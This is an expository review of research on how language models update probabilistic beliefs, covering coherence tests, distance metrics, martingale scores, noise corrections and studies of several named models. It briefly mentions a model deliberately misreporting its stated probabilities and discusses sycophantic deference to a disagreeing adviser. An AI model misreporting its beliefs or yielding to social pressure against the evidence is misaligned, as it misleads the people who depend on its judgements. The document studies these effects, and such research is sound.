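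If the stated probability contains everything the model's decision draws on, then anyone who knows that probability should learn nothing more about the patient from the decision. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though the failures were small for the stronger models. When a statistical predictor already had the stated probability, adding the decision reduced the predictor's squared error by 5 to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama.

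Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations, and clearly did not in only one, Llama on fever. Stated probabilities from the stronger models are therefore a usable but incomplete measure of their beliefs, which is consistent with what Smolin and Wilder found.

A model can fail the first test without hiding anything. If its stated number is a noisy reading of a stable belief, its decision is a second reading and adds information for that reason alone. Passing does not prove much either. Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent that states random numbers and acts at random would pass the first test, and that neither test rules out deliberate misreporting.

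### Separate chats and a single dialogue

Scoring an update requires at least two numbers, and they are comparable only if they belong to one set of beliefs. Filbry and colleagues checked this with Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair at the model's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. One exists whenever the probabilities break the basic axioms. The test had 30 scenarios about future events, ten for each of three rules. These are some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in separate chats:

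| Rule | Pair of events | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to 1 | China does, or does not, blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 | 35% and 88% |
| A narrower event is no more probable than a wider one | Russia controls at least 70%, or at least 75%, of Donbass at the end of October 2026 | 60% and 80% |
| Two wordings of one event get the same probability | At least 1,000 deaths, or a four-figure death toll, in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027 | 3% and 10% |

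At the first pair of prices, someone who bought a bet on each outcome would pay 1.23 for a certain return of 1.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B each answered the questions both in separate chats and with the earlier questions and answers in view. In separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. With the earlier questions and answers in view, violations fell for all three models, to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting set of beliefs across chats.

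The gap probably overstates the incoherence. The test counts a deviation of any size as a violation, and the models sampled their answers with some randomness, so even asking the same question twice could produce a violation. Coherence within a dialogue is also easy to achieve, because a model that has just output 35% can subtract it from 100%, even if the 35% was arbitrary.

Even so, the result matters for any study that takes the prior, the likelihood and the posterior from separate chats. The two answers about Taiwan imply different probabilities for a blockade, 35% (−0.89 bits in log odds) from the direct question and 12% (−2.87 bits) from its negation. An experimenter who took one as the prior and the other as the posterior would find an update of about 2 bits, equivalent to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, although the model had received no evidence. A mismatch between the posterior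 and Bayes' rule can therefore come from combining inconsistent answers from separate chats.

One remedy is to put the prior, the likelihoods and the evidence into one dialogue, as Filbry and colleagues did in their tests of updating. But earlier answers can then influence later ones, which is why Yamin and colleagues kept beliefs and decisions apart. If a study needs separate chats, asking for the prior several times without giving new evidence would show how much the numbers vary on their own.

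### What to compare the belief with

The most demanding comparison is with the Bayesian answer computed from a known process. In one *BayesBench* task, the model sees a series of coin flips and predicts the next one. With a uniform prior over the coin's bias, the correct probability of heads after t flips is (1 + heads)/(2 + t), so three heads in three flips give 0.8. Filbry and colleagues built a more elaborate version called ProteinWorld, in which the proteins and their properties are invented and the prompt gives the prior and every distribution needed to compute the likelihoods.

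Even an exact reference can be unfair if it relies on assumptions or information the model doesn't have. If a model's prior favors nearly fair coins, its estimates should stay closer to 0.5 than those of a formula with a uniform prior, so scoring it against that formula would make it look conservative. In another *BayesBench* task, models infer a film viewer's type from ratings. The reference uses each type's full distribution of ratings, but the prompt gives only the averages, so Samanta and colleagues treat the reference as an upper bound.

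When nobody knows the true likelihoods, experimenters can use the model's own to calculate the reference. For the game of 20 Questions, Filbry and colleagues asked the model how each candidate animal would answer each question, combined these likelihoods by Bayes' rule, and compared the result with the model's overall belief. A model that is sure penguins can fly could score perfectly if it eliminated penguins when the answer to "Can it fly?" was "no". This score measures consistency, so a good score doesn't mean the belief is accurate.

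The reference must also receive the same evidence as the model. Filbry and colleagues fed it the results of the experiments the model had chosen. In a separate comparison, they let a Bayesian agent choose its own experiments. This comparison measures the combined effect of the model's poor updating and poor choice of experiments.

### Distances between beliefs

Let p be the reference distribution over the hypotheses and q the model's. The total variation distance is

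TVD = ½ Σ |p(h) − q(h)|,

where the sum runs over all hypotheses h. It is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(h) log₂ [p(h)/q(h)].

It measures, in bits, how much worse q is than p at predicting the truth if p is correct. Reversing p and q gives a different number. Suppose the correct probabilities for three causes of the payment crash are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and two models give these answers:

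| Model's answer | TVD | KL(reference‖model) | KL(model‖reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.1 | 1.53 | 0.16 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Both answers misplace a tenth of the probability, but the first gives zero probability to a cause that is still possible, which would make the KL divergence from reference to model infinite. Filbry and colleagues avoid this by raising any probability below one in a million to that floor, which gives the 1.53. They chose this direction because they consider dismissing a possible hypothesis too early worse for scientific work than being slow to dismiss one that has been ruled out. The penalty depends heavily on the floor, and would be 0.53 with a floor of one in a thousand, so an average KL divergence can mostly reflect how often a model answered zero.

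This direction only lightly penalizes the opposite mistake, leaving probability on a hypothesis that the evidence has ruled out. If the evidence has completely cleared a suspect and the model still gives that suspect a probability of 0.1, with the others in the right proportions, the penalty is only 0.15 bits. In the reverse direction it would be infinite. A study of how models drop ruled-out hypotheses therefore needs the reverse KL divergence, or simply the probability left on those hypotheses.

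Neither distance shows whether the model moved too far or not far enough. For that, the score has to compare changes.

### Comparing the change with the evidence

Imran and colleagues introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) for this purpose. For two hypotheses c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence e, they compute

expected update = log [P(e | c₁) / P(e | c₂)],

observed update = log [P(c₁ | e) / P(c₂ | e)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)],

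with every probability taken from the model. The BCC is the correlation between the two updates over many cases. Under Bayes' rule they are equal, so the correlation is 1. It is also 1 for a model that always moves exactly half as far as it should, because correlation ignores scale. The slope of the observed update against the expected one measures the scale and corresponds to the evidence weight b.

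Imran and colleagues tested models from five families, with up to about 15 billion parameters and no training beyond text prediction. Among the models they report in detail, the BCC ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and was higher for larger models. The slopes were only 0.30 to 0.48, which would mean strong conservatism.

That reading is uncertain because a model's likelihood for a phrase is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is, and error in the variable on the horizontal axis flattens a slope. Imran and colleagues also used a separate instance of the model for each of the prior, the likelihood and the posterior. They say the cause of the low slopes is unclear, but suggest it may be related to the evidence phrases being far less probable than the hypothesis names.

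### Tests that need no reference

Some tests use only the sequence of beliefs. If a reasoner expects its belief to be higher tomorrow, it should raise the belief today. The expected value of the next belief must therefore equal the current belief, which mathematicians call the martingale property. He and colleagues test it by fitting a line to many updates:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × current belief + error.

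The slope β₁ is the Martingale score. A Bayesian's score is zero on average. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise further relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. A negative score means beliefs tend to move back from the extremes, as they do when a reasoner overreacts and then corrects.

The researchers scored six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum and decisions about whether to accept research papers. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves, under three different prompts. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type had a positive score. The average was 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. On forecasts, higher scores were associated with less accurate predictions.

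The models received no new outside evidence between steps, so the finding is about beliefs that become more fixed through a model's own reasoning. He et al. leave the question of how models respond to new evidence for later work.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derived from the same property the test that Augenblick and colleagues later applied to betting and financial markets. For a belief π(t) in a single hypothesis, Augenblick and Rabin define

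movement m = Σ [π(t+1) − π(t)]²,

uncertainty u(t) = π(t)[1 − π(t)],

and uncertainty reduction r as u at the start minus u at the end. The proof that a Bayesian's m and r are equal on average is short, because over one step m − r equals [2π(t) − 1] × [π(t) − π(t+1)]. The first factor is already fixed at time t, and the second has an expected value of zero. One of their examples is a person who watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance of two heads. Heads then tails takes the belief from 25% to 50% to 0%, a movement of 5/16, but the average over all four outcomes is 3/16, exactly the uncertainty at the start.

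The excess movement, m − r, is zero for any single update that starts from 0.5, so a test that always starts from even odds and asks for one update can't detect anything this way. Nor can the excess alone separate overreaction from base-rate neglect. Augenblick and Rabin distinguish the biases by comparing m and r separately with a Bayesian's values, which again requires a reference:

| Bias | Movement compared with Bayes | Uncertainty reduction compared with Bayes | Excess movement |
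|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaction | more | more | positive |
| Base-rate neglect | more | less | positive |
| Conservatism | less | less | negative |
| Overweighted prior | less | more | negative |

Over long sequences, the results for the two errors in weighing the prior hold only if the error is strong enough. Opposite errors can also cancel out, for example when a reasoner overreacts to weak early signals and underreacts to strong later ones.

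Both tests rely on averages over everything that could have happened, so they can mislead when the evidence is all negative. If the searcher starts 80% sure that the letter is in the desk, updates perfectly and finds the first seven drawers empty, the belief falls from 0.8 to 1/3. Its movement is 0.047, while its uncertainty rises from 0.160 to 0.222, so the excess movement is 0.109, which suggests overreaction. The slope of the seven changes against the beliefs before them is 0.48, which suggests entrenchment. Yet every belief is correct. The scores are misleading because they leave out the runs in which the searcher finds the letter and the belief jumps to 1. An experimenter who uses either test must include successful searches in the proportion that the prior implies.

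The starting beliefs must also be right on average. If a model starts with overconfident guesses and then updates correctly, it will keep moving away from those guesses, and its negative slope will look like overreaction.

### Noise that looks like overreaction

Akke and colleagues found a further problem, which affects both tests. Write the measured belief as b(t) = β(t) + ε(t), where β is the true belief and ε is an independent measurement error with mean zero and variance σ². If one reading happens to be too high, the next will probably be lower even if the belief has not changed. The error appears with a plus sign in the current belief and a minus sign in the change, so the measured slope for a rational agent tends to

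−σ² / [Var(β) + σ²].

With errors of about 0.05 and true beliefs that vary by about 0.2 (both as standard deviations), this is −0.06. Each measured change in belief also includes two errors, which adds 2σ² to the excess movement at every step, so a perfectly rational agent seems to overreact more as the task gets longer. Over 50 turns, the errors add 0.25, as much as the total movement expected of a Bayesian who goes from even odds to certainty.

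To correct the slope, Akke and colleagues bring in the reading from the turn before, b(t−1). Its error is unrelated to the errors in the current and next readings, so it cancels out of

corrected slope = Cov[b(t+1) − b(t), b(t−1)] / Cov[b(t), b(t−1)],

where Cov is the covariance. For movement, they estimate the noise and subtract it. Two successive changes share one error with opposite signs, so for a rational agent the product of the two changes averages −σ². Multiplying that average by −2 gives the amount to remove.

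They then tested the corrections on a simulated agent that was rational by construction. The agent searched for one best combination of components. After each guess it saw how many components matched, with some random error, and it computed its beliefs exactly. Akke and colleagues added noise to the beliefs at the level they had estimated for their judge model's readings, and ran 300 searches:

| Score for the rational agent | Uncorrected | Predicted from the noise | Corrected |
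|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale slope | −0.035 | −0.040 | +0.002 |
| Excess movement per step | +0.024 | +0.025 | −0.001 |

The 95% confidence intervals included zero for both corrected scores but not for the uncorrected ones. The corrections also worked when most beliefs were close to 0 or 1, where errors can't be symmetric.

The corrections assume that errors are independent from turn to turn, as they were in the simulation. A judge that misreads a model in the same way every time would break that assumption. The correction for movement would also remove part of a real bias if a model overreacts at one turn and retreats at the next, because noise produces the same pattern.

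Errors in reading beliefs inflate the measured movement, which casts doubt on any finding of overreaction based on uncorrected scores from noisy readings. Augenblick and Rabin, who found 20% more movement than expected among human forecasters of geopolitical events, knew this. They argued that small errors matter little and that it may be fair to call large random ones irrational. That argument is weaker when a judge reads a language model's beliefs, because the judge, rather than the model, may have made the errors.

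The main finding of He and colleagues still holds, because noise lowers the slope and the slopes they found were positive. If anything, the entrenchment was stronger than they reported. Their comparisons between conditions are less certain. They concluded that debate reduces entrenchment and that DeepSeek R1 is less prone to it than the other models, but noisier readings under debate or from R1 would also have lowered the scores. On forecasts, 12 of the 18 debate scores were slightly negative, none significantly so, and the bias in the simulation was large enough to produce most of them.

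Akke and colleagues' models still appeared to overreact after the correction. These models received new experimental results at every turn, while the models that He and colleagues found to be entrenched had only their own reasoning to respond to, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

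## Weighing a single piece of evidence for or against

Suppose the agent tracing the payment crash assigns a probability of 0.8 to the time limit being the cause. It searches the log for slow requests and finds none, a result whose true likelihood ratio is 1/3. The probability should fall to 0.57, but the agent lowers it to 0.31. Either of two errors could produce this drop in the odds from 4 to 4/9. The agent may have made a likelihood error, taking the ratio to be 1/9 and then applying Bayes' rule correctly. Or it may have made a combination error, judging the ratio correctly but giving the evidence a weight b of 2.

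Better arithmetic can fix errors in how a model combines likelihoods with its prior, but not errors in the likelihoods themselves. Experimenters can isolate the combination errors by stating the likelihoods in the prompt or by computing the reference posterior from the model's own likelihoods.

### Likelihoods of exactly zero

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for all the numbers in Bayes' rule. In the scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, learned that one of them had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. It also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses of that person's sex perform surgery. Over 420 sessions per model, the second estimates were close to what Bayes' rule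 gives from the model's other answers, about as close as those of 294 people in an earlier experiment.

However, in 99 to 100% of trials the models said that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. With that likelihood, the correct posterior is 100% whatever the prior, so a model that ignored its prior completely would also have passed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how the models combine a prior with evidence, but it does show that they round small likelihoods down to zero. In a long task, an agent that makes this error will permanently rule out causes that it should only have considered less probable.

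Claude's posteriors also depended on the order of the questions. All 210 were exactly 100% when it gave its likelihoods first, but the median was 95% when it gave them last. From even odds, a posterior of 95% would imply a likelihood ratio of 19, while 100% would imply an infinite one. The likelihood that a model states may therefore differ from the one implied by its update.

### When wrong arithmetic gives a better answer

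Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for models to incorporate evidence into their beliefs. They measured how far each update deviated from Bayes' rule, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often did better on the task than exact Bayesian ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities do not describe the world accurately.

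The payment crash shows how this can happen. If the agent takes the likelihood ratio to be 1/9 when it is 1/3, exact Bayesian arithmetic gives a probability of 0.31. An agent with the same likelihood error but an evidence weight of 0.5 multiplies the odds by the square root of 1/9, which is 1/3, and arrives at the correct 0.57. Its conservatism cancels its likelihood error, so correcting only the arithmetic would make its answer worse.

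*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a method that deliberately uses such a correction. A model scores how typical a piece of evidence would be under each outcome, and a program applies Bayes' rule. An exponent below 1 can reduce the effect of each likelihood, as b does in Grether's equation. The program hides the current probability from the model during scoring so that the existing belief doesn't influence the likelihood.

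A model's answer can also be wrong because its prior was wrong. In experiments with biased coins, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) attributes most deviations from the correct posterior to the models' priors rather than their updates.

### Evidence against a favoured answer

Bayes' rule treats evidence for and against a hypothesis in the same way, since evidence against a hypothesis is evidence that it is false. A model can therefore be biased against disconfirming evidence only relative to an answer it already favours or has stated.

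Measuring updates as changes in probability can make a model seem to overweight negative evidence when it doesn't. From a prior of 0.8, supporting evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability by 0.12, while equally strong evidence against lowers it by 0.23.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested only the direction in which evidence changes a model's confidence. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions about science, trivia and school mathematics, and had each model state an answer and the probability that the answer was right. Some prompts included a passage of evidence. A true passage should raise confidence, conflicting statements should lower it, and a passage from an unrelated question should leave it unchanged. The table shows GPT-4o's average confidence, with the share of correct answers in brackets.

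| Passage in the prompt | Science | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 (0.730) | 0.915 (0.940) | 0.924 (0.240) |
| True | 0.986 (0.915) | 0.933 (0.960) | 0.991 (0.970) |
| Conflicting | 0.875 (0.675) | 0.866 (0.860) | 0.883 (0.165) |
| Irrelevant | 0.861 (0.700) | 0.878 (0.935) | 0.890 (0.195) |
| True, with conflicting sentences added | 0.977 (0.905) | 0.926 (0.955) | 0.957 (0.960) |

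True passages raised both models' confidence on all three kinds of question, while conflicting passages significantly lowered only GPT-4o's confidence. Irrelevant passages lowered GPT-4o's confidence about as much as conflicting ones did, although they have a likelihood ratio of 1 and so should have left it unchanged. Base-rate neglect, which means giving the prior too little weight, has this effect. On the trivia questions, where accuracy barely changed, the drop corresponds to a prior weight of roughly 0.8 instead of 1.

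Adding conflicting sentences to a true passage had little effect on GPT-4o. A model that knows the subject can recognise false sentences and is right to discount them, so this result doesn't establish that GPT-4o favours supporting evidence.

A more serious difficulty is that the hypothesis being measured changes whenever the model's answer does. When GPT-3.5-turbo saw conflicting passages about mathematics, its average confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. It probably believed the false passages and became confident in new answers. If so, the higher average hides a large shift away from its original answers. To measure disconfirmation, an experimenter has to track the probability of the original answer even after the model has abandoned it.

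Kim and colleagues also compared stronger and weaker evidence for the correct answer, such as a reputable source and an anonymous post. Both models stated higher confidence with the stronger evidence. They could therefore rank evidence by strength, though this doesn't show that they adjusted their confidence by the right amount.

### An adviser who disagrees

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tracked what happened to a model's original answer in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They measured its confidence from token probabilities, rescaled to match its accuracy. A second prompt described another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and either gave or withheld that model's answer. The researchers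 invented this adviser so they could make it agree or disagree at will. They asked 2,000 questions in each condition.

The ideal observer uses the model's initial confidence as the prior and the adviser's stated accuracy as the likelihood. In the main comparison, a placeholder replaced the model's first answer, so the model could not see it. On average, the model's confidence in that answer moved 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer's when the adviser disagreed, and 1.095 times as far when the adviser agreed.

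The difference between these two ratios overstates the asymmetry, because confidence can't rise above 1. Suppose the model starts at 0.9 and an adviser with 80% accuracy agrees. The ideal observer moves to 0.97, so even a jump to complete certainty would be only 1.4 times the correct change. If the adviser disagrees, the model's change could be up to 4.3 times the correct one.

The ideal observer may also give agreement too much weight. According to the prompt, the adviser had been trained on exactly the same dataset, and a model with the same training would tend to make the same mistakes. Its agreement would then be weaker evidence than the ideal observer assumes, and a ratio of 1.1 would be an overreaction. The study is therefore better evidence that Gemma overreacts to disagreement than that it weighs agreement correctly.

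### When the model can see its own answer

In an ordinary conversation, the model can see what it said before. Kumaran and colleagues reproduced this in half of the conditions by showing Gemma its first answer. The table gives the average of Gemma's final confidence in that answer minus the ideal observer's, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Adviser | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
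|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | 0.086 |

When Gemma received no advice, seeing its own answer made it overconfident by 0.21. This entrenchment occurred even though the model had learned nothing new. After advice that disagreed with its answer, Gemma was much too unsure of the answer if it was hidden and slightly too sure of it if it was visible. It abandoned hidden answers 85% of the time, but visible ones only 39% of the time.

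The overreaction to disagreement persisted when the answer was visible. After the researchers subtracted the average boost from seeing the answer, the change was still 2.0 times the ideal. The overreaction and the boost partly cancelled, so an experimenter who tested only ordinary conversations would have reported mild stubbornness and missed both errors. An agent is in a similar position when its transcript already names the time limit as the likely cause.

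Gemma was not simply copying its earlier answer. In a separate test, it had to pick the even number from a pair. When the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one, Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they left its own answer in place.

### Weak evidence counts for too much

Kumaran and colleagues also measured how confident Gemma had to be before it resisted a disagreeing adviser. For a question with two options, Bayes' rule favours the adviser's answer whenever the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence. Gemma switched to the adviser's answer much more readily than this rule implies. The last two columns below give these thresholds as log odds, to compare the actual strength of the advice with the strength Gemma treated it as having.

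| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal threshold for resisting | Gemma's threshold | True strength of the advice (bits) | Strength implied by Gemma's threshold (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.2 | 4.6 |

An adviser that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so its answer should not change any belief. Gemma nevertheless switched more often than not when its confidence was below a threshold of 0.77. At the corresponding thresholds for more accurate advisers, its evidence weight was about 6 for 60% accuracy and 3.8 for 70%. Augenblick and colleagues found a similar decline in people, who overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, although Gemma's overreaction was much larger. The average ratio of 2.58 must also come from the less accurate advisers, because when a perfectly accurate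 adviser disagrees, the correct posterior is zero and overreaction is impossible.

The result at 50% suggests that Gemma treated disagreement itself as a sign of a mistake. That would be a likelihood error, although it looks like a combination error because the prompt stated the adviser's accuracy. A model may not use a likelihood stated in its prompt.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found a related pattern in forecasts. They showed six models charts of a random series in which each value equals the previous one multiplied by a constant ρ, plus noise. The latest value is strong evidence about the next when ρ is close to 1, and useless when ρ is 0. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash overreacted to the latest value. Their forecasts implied too high a ρ, and the error was larger when the true ρ was lower and the latest value was therefore weaker evidence.

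The larger models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, forecast the next value almost correctly but showed the same bias when forecasting five steps ahead. The latest value is weaker evidence about a value five steps ahead, because its correct weight is ρ⁵ instead of ρ. If ρ is 0.8, the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.33. Telling these models the formula behind the series made their forecasts of the next value worse.

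Bini and colleagues also put ten classic questions about belief to 12 models from 2022 to 2024, including tests of base-rate neglect, confirmation bias and neglect of sample size. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, Llama 3 70B to five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. Larger and newer models did better, but the questions come from well-known psychology experiments, so the models may have recalled some of the correct answers.

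Models can also give evidence too little weight, especially when they must interpret it themselves. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, asked Llama-3.1-70B which hands its opponent might hold in two-player poker. They compared 1,084 of its beliefs with two references, one based only on the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were slightly but clearly closer to the reference that ignored the actions. To learn from a bet, a player must estimate how often each type of hand would lead to it, and a model that can't do this will seem conservative even if its arithmetic is sound. The model also showed severe base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to the prior. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, likewise found weights different from 1 on both priors and signals when models played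 households and chief executives.

### One model, several results

*AutoDiscovery* (2025), which presents a system that searches for surprising scientific results, reports what looks like the opposite of conservatism. GPT-4o started with a strong prior belief in a hypothesis. After it saw experimental evidence about the hypothesis, its belief fell to 0.51, whereas explicitly combining the prior with the evidence gave 0.74. The paper concludes that the model ignored its prior and suggests that training to follow instructions is a likely cause.

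This single example doesn't establish that the model gave its prior no weight. A model that used its prior but overweighted the evidence could also have ended at 0.51. The experimenters could distinguish these explanations by repeating the test with the same evidence and different priors. The 0.74 figure is also open to question, because the explicit update treats repeated samples of the model's own judgement as data, so its result depends on how many samples it counts.

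GPT-4o took part in five of these experiments, with very different results:

| Experiment | Evidence | Measure of belief | Result for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | A passage of conflicting statements | Stated probability | Confidence fell slightly |
| Kumaran and colleagues | An adviser's disagreement | Token probabilities | Confidence fell too far |
| Vitali and Banaji | A fact about one person | Stated percentages | Close to Bayes, with likelihoods of zero |
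| *AutoDiscovery* | An experimental result | Samples of its judgement | Belief fell to 0.51, not 0.74 |
| Bini and colleagues | The latest value in a chart | Numerical forecast | Overreaction, mostly to weak evidence |

These results must differ largely because the tasks do, including in where the evidence comes from. Chat models learn partly from human ratings, which can train them to give way too readily when someone such as an adviser disagrees, a tendency called sycophancy. *BASIL* (2025) proposes measuring its effect on belief by comparing a model's stated posterior with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own prior. A search tool that returns nothing exerts no social pressure, so Gemma's overreaction to an adviser may not carry over to failed searches.

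How strongly a model appears to update also depends on how its belief is measured. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's average stated confidence never fell below 0.83, even on mathematics questions where it was right only 17% of the time. Stated confidence that stays this high leaves little room to show a large update. Token probabilities for two options can shift almost entirely from one to the other, so the same model might look conservative when measured by stated confidence and overreactive when measured by token probabilities.

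The type of model also differs. All the models in Imran and colleagues' experiment had learned only to predict text, and they updated their beliefs less than their own likelihoods implied, partly because some updates went in the wrong direction. Across 6,460 cases, the share of updates in the right direction ranged from 64% for the smallest Pythia model listed to 76% for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. Consistency with Bayes' rule rose steadily with model size, with a correlation of 0.91 between the coherence coefficient and the logarithm of the number of parameters.

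These models had no adviser to defer to and no earlier answer to stick to, so their conservatism is compatible with Gemma's overreaction. Distorted likelihoods may also partly explain the conservatism, since the models fell further short of the expected update when the evidence phrase was less probable.

Finally, most of these experiments gave the models little or no opportunity to reason. For example, Kumaran and colleagues told their models to reply with a single line naming an option. Filbry and colleagues found that models failed to update accurately without reasoning, even in a simple setting where a formula gives the exact posterior. Kumaran and colleagues tested one reasoning model, o1-preview, and it also tended to stick to an answer it could see. But they couldn't check whether it overreacted to disagreement, because they had no access to its token probabilities.

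## Carrying evidence forward from turn to turn

An agent in a long task has to combine dozens of results, so a small error in weighing each one can add up to a large error in the final belief. The agent also has no stored number for its belief that it can adjust after each result.

### Rereading instead of remembering

A language model's parameters stay fixed while it works, so anything it carries from one turn to the next has to be in its context, the text it receives as input. A person who finds nothing in a log can revise a hunch and then forget the log, but a model has to compute its belief from the context each time it needs one. To get the belief right, it has to find every result, weigh each one correctly and count each one once.

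Suppose the agent tracing the payment crash starts at even odds that the time limit is the cause. It then runs three independent log searches, and each comes back clean, with a likelihood ratio of 1/3. Small lapses in accumulation change the answer a good deal:

| What the agent does | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Counts each result once | 1/27 | 0.036 |
| Overlooks one result | 1/9 | 0.10 |
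| Halves the weight of the older results at every turn | 1/6.8 | 0.13 |
| Starts from its own note of "25%", written after the first search, and then counts all three results | 1/81 | 0.012 |

A model can easily count the same evidence twice, because the note summarises results that are still in the transcript. Its earlier answer can also influence it, even when it doesn't double count results. Gemma became overconfident by 0.21 just from seeing its own first answer.

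### A hundred coin flips

Samanta and colleagues ran their *BayesBench* tasks on seven open models: LLaMA 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. In the coin task, each model saw 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. After each flip, the researchers prompted the model with the total numbers of heads and tails and asked it to predict the next flip. They took the probability it assigned to the token "heads" as its estimate.

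The estimates usually moved in the right direction, and larger models separated the three coins more clearly. But smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. The prompt contained the totals, so the models didn't need to remember the flips. The task therefore tests whether a model can turn a count into a probability, which is only the last step in accumulating evidence.

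The average error doesn't show which mistake a model made. LLaMA 3 8B's estimates were off by an average of 0.25, 0.12 and 0.07 for the three coins. After 25 heads in 100 flips, the correct estimate is 0.255, so a model that never moved from 0.5 and a model that went all the way to 0 would both be off by about 0.25. At least one small model didn't simply stay near the middle. Answering 0.5 every time would have given an average error of roughly 0.18, but Qwen 2.5 3B's was 0.264 with one flip per message and 0.153 with ten.

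Samanta and colleagues interpret the larger models' extreme estimates as overreaction, but the wording of the question allows another explanation. A model that correctly believes the coin lands heads a quarter of the time should predict tails on every flip, because it would then be right 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% if it predicted heads on a quarter of the flips. Its token probability for "heads" would be close to zero even though its belief was correct. Asking for the chance of heads as a number would help distinguish the two explanations. Samanta and colleagues caution that their probes don't measure a model's internal belief directly.

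### Knowing the viewer but not the rating

In the *BayesBench* recommender task, the prompt describes four types of film viewer by their average rating for each of 50 films, with the titles replaced by labels such as "Item 14". The model then receives one viewer's ratings one at a time. After each rating, it predicts the viewer's type and their rating for a film outside the list. The table gives the average total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the Bayesian ones, where 0 is a perfect match.

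| Model | Viewer type | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 3B | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Larger models identified the type better, although even the best was far from the reference, which is only an upper bound. Surprisingly, the models that identified the type better gave rating predictions further from the Bayesian ones (last column). Across the seven models, the two distances have a correlation of −0.87.

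Part of this may again come from inferring a model's belief from a forced choice. Suppose viewers of the correct type give the film three stars with probability 0.2, four with 0.5 and five with 0.3. A model that picks four stars with certainty gives the best single answer, but its distance from the correct distribution is 0.5, while a uniform guess that gives each of the five ratings a probability of 0.2 has a distance of only 0.4.

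The scoring method doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Samanta and colleagues also measured the error of the average predicted rating, which penalises overconfidence less. When they told each model which viewer type it had just judged most likely, this error fell for some models, though the gains were modest and uneven. Those models had inferred something useful about the viewer but had not fully used it in their predictions.

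The model replied to each rating with its latest guess about the type, and these guesses also stayed in the conversation. An early wrong guess could have influenced later ones, but the reported results don't isolate this effect.

### Forgetting old evidence

A model may also give old evidence less weight than new. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) tested this with the base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Each model saw 100 rolls of a loaded die, or 100 numbers scattered around a mean, and predicted the next one at every step. Halfway through, the die began to favour a different face, or the mean jumped from 2 to −2.

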